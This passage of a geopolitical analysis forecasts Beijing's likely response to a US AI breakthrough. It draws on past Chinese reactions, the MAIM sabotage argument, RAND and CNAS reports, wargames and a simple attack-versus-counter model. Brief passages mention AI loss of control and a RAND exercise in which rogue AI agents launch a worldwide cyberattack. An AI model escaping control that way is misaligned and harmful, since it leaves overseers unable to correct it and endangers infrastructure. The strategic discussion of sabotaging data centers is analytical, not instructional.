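The record is even weaker on whether Chinese leaders considered an attack and rejected it. Betts notes that Americans seriously discussed preventive attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s and on China in the 1960s, at levels not far below the top, although the proposals never got very far. Beijing may have held a similar discussion about some American leap, and as long as leaks are rare, the lack of any report should barely change our estimate of whether it did. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30 percent chance of such a discussion and a 10 percent chance that outsiders would have learned of it if it happened. In 1,000 such situations, 300 would include a discussion, of which 270 would stay secret, and the other 700 would not include one. Hearing of no discussion would therefore lower the estimate from 30 percent to 270 in 970, or about 28 percent.

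### When a program looks like a response

Calling all of these programs "responses" may also overstate American influence on them. CNAS (2015) states the usual American view when it describes Chinese and Russian military buildups as "specifically designed to undermine American advantages." That is accurate for some programs, but for others the main evidence is that China acted after the United States did.

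Such a sequence is likely even by chance, because there is usually a recent American event to point to. Consider ten of them: Reagan's speech, the Gulf War, the Taiwan Strait crisis, the Belgrade bombing, the end of the ABM Treaty, the invasion of Iraq, Stuxnet, Snowden's disclosures, the decision to put THAAD in South Korea, and the first large Starlink launch. The three-year periods after these events cover, counting overlaps once, about 28 of the 39 years between March 1983 and May 2022. A Chinese decision with purely domestic causes, made at a random moment in those 39 years, would have had about a 70 percent chance of coming within three years after one of these events.

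Several programs had important domestic causes. Zhao Ziyang wanted a national technology policy before he had heard of Reagan's missile defense program. China's conventional missiles came from an arms industry that needed export sales and a missile force that needed a role. The DF-31 was under development well before Clinton announced his interceptors. Cunningham's continuing research suggests that the key factor in the recent nuclear buildup was a change in who influences nuclear strategy within China. If she is right, the buildup, which is the largest "response" in the table, may have had less to do with American missile defense than its size suggests.

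American analysts misread China partly because they know the American side of the story best and tend to look there for causes. Kulacki (2009) adds that the U.S. government's translation service relied on hundreds of contractors without training in aerospace engineering or Chinese military terms, and that the translations were uneven in quality. In their talk at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he and Jeffrey Lewis also objected to treating China as a single rational decision-maker. Officials in the PLA's armaments department may want a weapon for reasons that the leaders who set foreign policy do not share. An analyst who sees only the finished weapon can easily mistake the outcome of several bureaucratic interests for a plan aimed at Washington.

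One can also understate American influence. Chinese officials often have reason to say that a weapon is not aimed at anyone. American actions can also influence a program that had domestic origins, as when the leadership ordered more conventional missiles after the United States granted Lee a visa.

A Chinese document that names the American event would be better evidence of a response than timing, as would a sudden change in a budget or schedule, or a design that makes sense only against an American system. The response to the Gulf War clearly meets this standard, because the CMC ordered a study of that war and the 1993 guideline drew on it. The search for weapons after Belgrade meets it too, since Jiang ordered it in reaction to the bombing. The anti-ship ballistic missile was designed to hit large warships, and only the United States was likely to send carriers to defend Taiwan. The evidence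 for the 863 program is mixed, because its cover letter named Star Wars but much of its money went to biotechnology. The evidence is weakest for the silo fields, where neither the date of the decision nor the reason for it is known.

The distinction matters for forecasting because a program that China would have built anyway is weak evidence of how it reacts to the United States. If half of the apparent responses had mainly domestic causes, then American leaps changed Chinese behavior less than the table suggests. A forecaster who watches only for the next American leap could then miss a large buildup that China starts for domestic reasons.

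## What Beijing might do after an American AI breakthrough

This record is thin, and AI may change much faster than missiles or satellites did. Suppose an American company builds an AI system that can do most scientific research with little human help, and China has nothing comparable. If Beijing behaves as it has since 1983, it will copy the system, steal what it can, protect its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, look for new threats to make and call for international rules. It also will not attack the United States to stop the program. This forecast depends on Chinese leaders believing they have time to respond, and they might not believe that about AI.

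### If Beijing responds as it has before

Copying would begin first, and Chinese companies would do much of it without waiting for orders. Two months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos, the founder of one security company was calling for a Chinese equivalent. A new national program might take longer, since Beijing typically took about two years to reach its first decision in the earlier cases. But China already has strong AI laboratories, a chip fund and a national AI plan, so it could spend much more without adopting a new strategy. The breakthrough would also help Chinese engineers by showing that the result is possible, even if they had to guess at the method.

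Theft could matter more for AI than it did for weapons. A country that steals the plans for an aircraft still needs factories and experienced engineers to build it, but a copy of a model's weights is the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over the internet at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, so a company that watches its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing. The thief would also need chips to run the model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

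Chinese leaders would worry about their nuclear forces if AI helped the United States find mobile missiles and submarines, or disrupt the orders to fire them. They could speed up what they are already doing by loading more of China's new silos, keeping some warheads on missiles in peacetime and cutting command systems off from outside networks. These steps would make an American first strike less attractive, but a force that is always ready to fire gives officers less time to tell a false alarm from an attack.

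Beijing would probably also want new ways to hurt the United States in a crisis. Large data centers are obvious targets because they stay in one place and need enormous amounts of electricity. Iran has already attacked data centers in wartime, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. With access like Volt Typhoon's to the power grid or a data center's cooling system, China could threaten to shut down American AI without firing a missile. The earlier cases suggest that China would prepare such an attack for a war over Taiwan, and perhaps hint at it, but would not carry it out in peacetime to stop an AI program.

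Beijing would turn to diplomacy early if Washington had not yet put the system to military use. It would probably repeat its calls for human control of AI and for United Nations rules, and it could use the dialogue and the incident channel it agreed on with Washington in 2026.

AI itself does not meet Cunningham's criteria for replacing nuclear threats because it is a general-purpose technology. A government can threaten to destroy satellites or shut down a power grid, but a threat to use AI gives an adversary little idea of what will happen.

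But AI could improve China's other forces. If it gave China a large advantage on the battlefield, Cunningham thinks Beijing might give up strategic substitution and plan to win a conventional war outright. Autonomous guidance also makes drones harder to stop and so more useful for making threats. Ukraine has already used dozens of small, cheap drones to attack Russia's nuclear bombers.

American AI could also weaken China's existing threats. For example, a model that finds and fixes software flaws makes cyberattacks less useful for coercion. Cunningham says that if China lost confidence in its non-nuclear weapons, it might reconsider its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, though her current research has found little sign of such a change.

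Her theory also suggests that Beijing would hurry if Chinese leaders saw that China had lost bargaining power. A confrontation over Taiwan in which American AI disabled Chinese networks would show them this, whereas a record test score would show them only that American engineers were ahead.

### Why AI could break the pattern

China took years to answer earlier American leaps, and it might not have that long after an AI breakthrough. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better ones, so progress keeps accelerating. A small lead could then become a large one. Suppose China is four months behind when AI makes American research ten times faster. When China reaches the same point four months later, the Americans will have made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If Chinese research then speeds up equally, China will still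 be four months behind, but the gap in ability will be ten times as large. The lag of a few months that outsiders now measure is therefore reassuring only while progress stays fairly steady.

However, better software does not immediately produce more military power. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. New weapons also need factories and tests. Delaney expects the acceleration to last months or years. That would probably give China time to notice and respond, but it would be too short to repeat the slow buildup that followed the Gulf War.

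A more serious reason to expect different behavior is that Chinese leaders might fear for the survival of their state. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that governments facing such a threat could risk nuclear war to stop it. None of the earlier leaps seems to have frightened Beijing that much.

China's nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage. Suppose China had 400 armed intercontinental missiles, and American forces had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight. If the outcomes were independent, four missiles would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 400 would be less than 2 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per missile, there would be a one in three chance that at least one got through. A cyberattack on the command system might stop many missiles at once, which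 would make the calculation much less comforting for China. Delaney replies that a government can keep such systems physically separate from other networks.

Nuclear weapons would not protect China from everything, though. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and production
- influence over the information people see
- new military capabilities
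- loss of control over the AI itself
- the political effects that follow

A Chinese leader might fear that American AI would leave China's economy far behind or turn the Chinese public against the Communist Party. Nuclear weapons would be of little use against either threat.

To act on such fears, Chinese leaders would have to believe several uncertain things. Patell and Guest list three: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If they gave each even odds, they would put the chance of all three at 1 in 8. They might also expect to catch up later, in which case they would only need to get through a few dangerous years.

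Poor information could make Beijing either complacent or panicked. Chinese analysts can test the American models on sale, but companies keep some of their best systems private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a Washington roundtable of about 80 people warned that limited transparency could lead to miscalculation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

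The PLA might also mistake a company's work for a government program. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although a company in London had built it.

Espionage could correct some of these mistakes, and Delaney doubts that American companies can keep Chinese intelligence from following their progress. But a spy who learns what a model can do may still be unable to predict its effects, and Chinese policymakers may pay little attention to reports about AGI, which is not their goal, according to Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

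*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but this could change if an intelligence explosion were evident. Beijing could therefore stay calm for a long time and then suddenly become alarmed, leaving little time for its usual responses.

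China is also far stronger than it was in 1999, so weakness would be less of a reason for restraint. Its hackers could do serious damage to American infrastructure. But it also has less vulnerable nuclear forces, better AI laboratories and more to lose in a war, so it isn't obvious that these changes make an attack more likely overall.

Taiwan may be the most dangerous part of this problem. Its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American soil, though it would not disable the chips American companies already have. Beijing has wanted Taiwan since long before modern AI, but fear of an American breakthrough could influence when it acts.

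### What the research on preventive attack says

Research on preventive attacks over AI is new and consists mostly of reasoning from general theories of war. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out when such an attack would make sense. Its four main variables, as quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), are what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has more reason to wait.

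The RAND paper applies these variables to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, as Burdette and Demelash found in an earlier working paper. So if the United States had AGI and saw China about to build its own, it would be more likely to attack than China is now to attack to prevent an American monopoly. There are no past cases, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about scenarios, but it is a useful warning against looking for danger only in Beijing.

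CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. A Chinese attack to prevent an American monopoly would have to come while the United States was on the cusp, or soon after it succeeded. An American attack to keep a monopoly would come later, as China approached AGI. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI does not arrive as a single, observable event. Beijing might then miss its best time to act, or act when no breakthrough was near.

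One of the report's nine recommendations is that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, includes military strikes on Chinese data centers among the options, though the French technology site Developpez.com quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of how close each country is to AGI.

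The proposed strikes got most of the attention. Wilkins (2026) put them in the headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and the Chinese news site Guancha said the proposal used an imagined technology to justify attacking China's civilian infrastructure. Such proposals could persuade Chinese leaders that conflict is inevitable, which is one of RAND's variables, even though a think tank's report is not government policy. If they believed an American strike was imminent, they might also find preemption easier to justify than a preventive attack.

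### The case for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is much less reassuring than RAND's. It argues that great powers will use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people in every strategically important area. They might hack the rival's data centers or even bomb them. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think it already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

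Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China will act against American AI and delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If China does this, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

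Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The first two alone give 42 percent, which is Delaney's implied estimate of the chance that China would successfully sabotage American AI if the United States got that far ahead. This is not the chance of war, since hacking alone could cause the delay. The possible actions start with cyberattacks and escalate to hiring criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers, firing conventional missiles and finally using nuclear weapons, which would break China's no-first-use pledge. Delaney thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

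These figures are one researcher's judgment. If each estimate were 20 points lower, the result would fall from 25 percent to 8 percent. The first estimate seems high for now, because Beijing does not yet treat AGI as the key to national power, though Delaney expects its awareness to grow. The second goes well beyond the historical record, which contains no known case of China sabotaging an American program to stop it.

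One practical difficulty with MAIM is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. An American company could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Delaney answers that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that China could make its limits clear by starting with minor sabotage. That would work only if Washington recognized the sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a larger attack.

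Researchers also disagree about whether companies should protect their data centers. RAND recommends spreading and hardening them so that an attack on a few sites could not stop the work. A later RAND proposal, AGI Rideout, makes such resilience a main aim of American strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became safe from hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes could deter them. People who want MAIM to work might therefore prefer weaker cybersecurity and remote sites, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

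Hardening seems the better advice if it covers physical attack as well as hacking. A government that cannot stop a program even with missiles has little reason to fire them. Protection against hacking alone could be dangerous, because it would block the mildest form of attack but not the worst.

### Reassurance and threats

Other proposals are meant to make China less afraid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington promise in advance not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. They admit that this is hard, because a superpower with a decisive advantage might gain so much from breaking its promise that damage to its reputation would hardly matter. A later president might also have different goals from the one who made the promise. But if Chinese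 leaders already doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, a partly convincing promise might be enough to keep them from attacking.

Beijing could also threaten an attack without carrying it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a fictional story in which an American company, working with the government, builds a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war if the work continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree to slow American development, with inspections mostly in the United States because it has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China might get older American models or a share of the economic gains in return.

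Threats of this kind would fit China's past behavior better than a sudden attack would, though the story is not a forecast. China has often tried to gain leverage by showing that it could cause harm. But it did not threaten war to stop an American program in any of the earlier cases, and it used trade to put heavy pressure on South Korea over THAAD.

### Exercises without Chinese players

Governments and think tanks also use exercises to study how people might behave in a crisis. RAND's published AI exercises provide very little evidence of how Beijing might respond, because nobody in them plays China.

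*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president, and China's decisions were scripted. The participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support.

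The participants' beliefs about the technology strongly affected their advice. Those who thought that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. They also wanted a government that could quickly judge whether a company's claims were true. If Chinese advisers disagree in the same ways, a forecaster needs to know which of them Xi listens to.

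In another report in the series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* study of a "robot insurgency," participants played the president's top security officials in a scenario where rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. They found they needed to know who was responsible before they could decide how other countries should respond. This matters for China because a failure in an American AI system could look like Chinese sabotage, or the other way around.

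In a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played China's military leaders, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an account by a journalist who took part. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in which American ships had begun patrolling with the Taiwanese navy. Such players can raise possibilities that planners have missed, but they know Chinese thinking mainly through the same incomplete sources as everyone else, so their choices are evidence of what Americans expect from Beijing.

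### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how the arguments fit together. Let D be the loss that Chinese leaders fear if the United States gains a decisive advantage, in arbitrary units. An attack lowers the probability of that loss by r and costs C. A counter, which here includes catching up, lowers it by a and costs K. If p is the probability of the loss when China does nothing, the expected cost is (p − r)D + C after an attack and (p − a)D + K after a counter. Attack is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which simplifies to:

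(r − a)D > C − K

The left side is the extra protection from an attack, and the right side is its extra cost. Suppose that D = 300, r = 0.3, C = 40 and K = 5, so the extra cost is 35. If a counter lowers the probability by a = 0.2, the extra protection from an attack is worth 0.1 × 300 = 30, and the counter is the better choice. If the counter comes too late and a is only 0.05, the extra protection is worth 0.25 × 300 = 75, and the attack is the better choice. The choice changes when a falls below about 0.18, even though the attack's cost and effectiveness stay the same.

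The next table shows what else could change the result. K is 5 in every row, and each choice's net gain is relative to doing nothing.

| Case | D | r | a | C | Net gain from attack | Net gain from counter | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counter works in time | 300 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 | 50 | 55 | Counter |
| The counter comes too late | 300 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40 | 50 | 10 | Attack |
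| Late counter, but data centers are hard to destroy | 300 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 | −10 | 10 | Counter |
| Late counter, but leaders put the danger at only 1 in 8 | 300 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 40 | −2.5 | 10 | Counter |
| Late counter, but an attack is more likely to start a nuclear war | 300 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | −10 | 10 | Counter |
| The same, but leaders think losing is as bad as nuclear war | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | 200 | 45 | Attack |

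The fourth row uses the 1 in 8 chance from the three doubts Patell and Guest list. An attack cannot remove more danger than leaders believe exists, so r is at most 0.125.

Forty units is a low estimate of the expected harm to China from openly attacking the United States. If a nuclear war would do China 1,000 units of harm, then C = 40 allows at most a 4 percent chance of causing one, even if the attack harms China in no other way. A missile strike on American soil would surely carry a higher risk than that. The second row is therefore more plausible for covert sabotage than for a missile strike. A missile strike becomes attractive only if leaders think losing the race is about as bad as a nuclear war.

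The same inequality fits China's response to Reagan's missile shield. China had time to find an answer, so a was high, and there was almost nothing for it to destroy, so r was close to zero. With an American AI breakthrough, a could be lower if China discovered it late, and r could be higher if the work depended on a few huge data centers that China could target.

The model leaves out several possibilities. China could sabotage a program while also trying to catch up. An attack could make Washington more hostile and more determined to use its advantage, which would lower r or even make it negative. Chinese leaders might also wait for better information and lose their chance. No one knows the true values, so the model can show which beliefs matter but not how likely an attack is.

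Another model, published by RAND, examines how a country decides whether to speed up its work on AGI, weighing the benefits of being first against the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the model here, such dangers would give Beijing another reason to want American AI stopped, but would also give Washington a reason to agree to a slowdown.

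### Signs to watch for

Some observable signs could help distinguish a China that is trying to catch up from one that is preparing to attack:

| Area | Catching up or building a counter | Preparing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Calls for faster progress and international rules | Warnings that an American program threatens the state's survival, perhaps with a deadline for stopping it |
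| Hacking | Theft of model weights and research | Intrusions into the power and cooling systems of data centers, which hold little worth stealing |
| Nuclear forces | More launchers and warning satellites over several years | Many mobile missiles leaving their bases and submarines going to sea within days |
| Talks | Use of the incident channel and proposals for inspections | A sudden end to talks, with diplomats and citizens leaving the United States |
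| PLA training | Exercises that use AI in ordinary operations | Repeated practice against models of American AI data centers |
| Chinese data centers | Rapid expansion near cheap electricity | A rush to disperse them or move them underground |

The early signs of an attack would mostly be changes in what Chinese officials believe. In the model, attack looks attractive when China can no longer catch up and the country with AGI would dominate the rest, so it would be a warning sign if officials began to write that both were true. A more confident China that bought every American chip it could get would be less worrying, even if it was spending far more on AI. Progress in the United States matters too. Participants in the Washington roundtable suggested watching for systems that automate research or work independently for long periods, which are also the abilities most likely to convince Beijing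 that it is running out of time.

None of the signs in the right-hand column proves that an attack is coming. China might send missiles and submarines out of their bases because it fears an American strike, and preparations for a war over Taiwan would produce much the same signs. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that Beijing is preparing to attack American AI. If a sign appears in 80 percent of such cases and in 10 percent of all others, seeing it raises the chance to only about 14 percent. Several different signs together would be much stronger evidence, unless they all came from the same unrelated crisis.

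Covert sabotage would be the hardest response to recognize. A cut cable, a fire at a substation or a training run that keeps failing could each be an accident, and a saboteur would try to make it look like one. An unexplained series of failures at several American AI companies, with no similar trouble in other industries, would be a better sign of sabotage than any single event. The new incident channel might help the two governments deal with a real accident, if they can agree on what to report through it.
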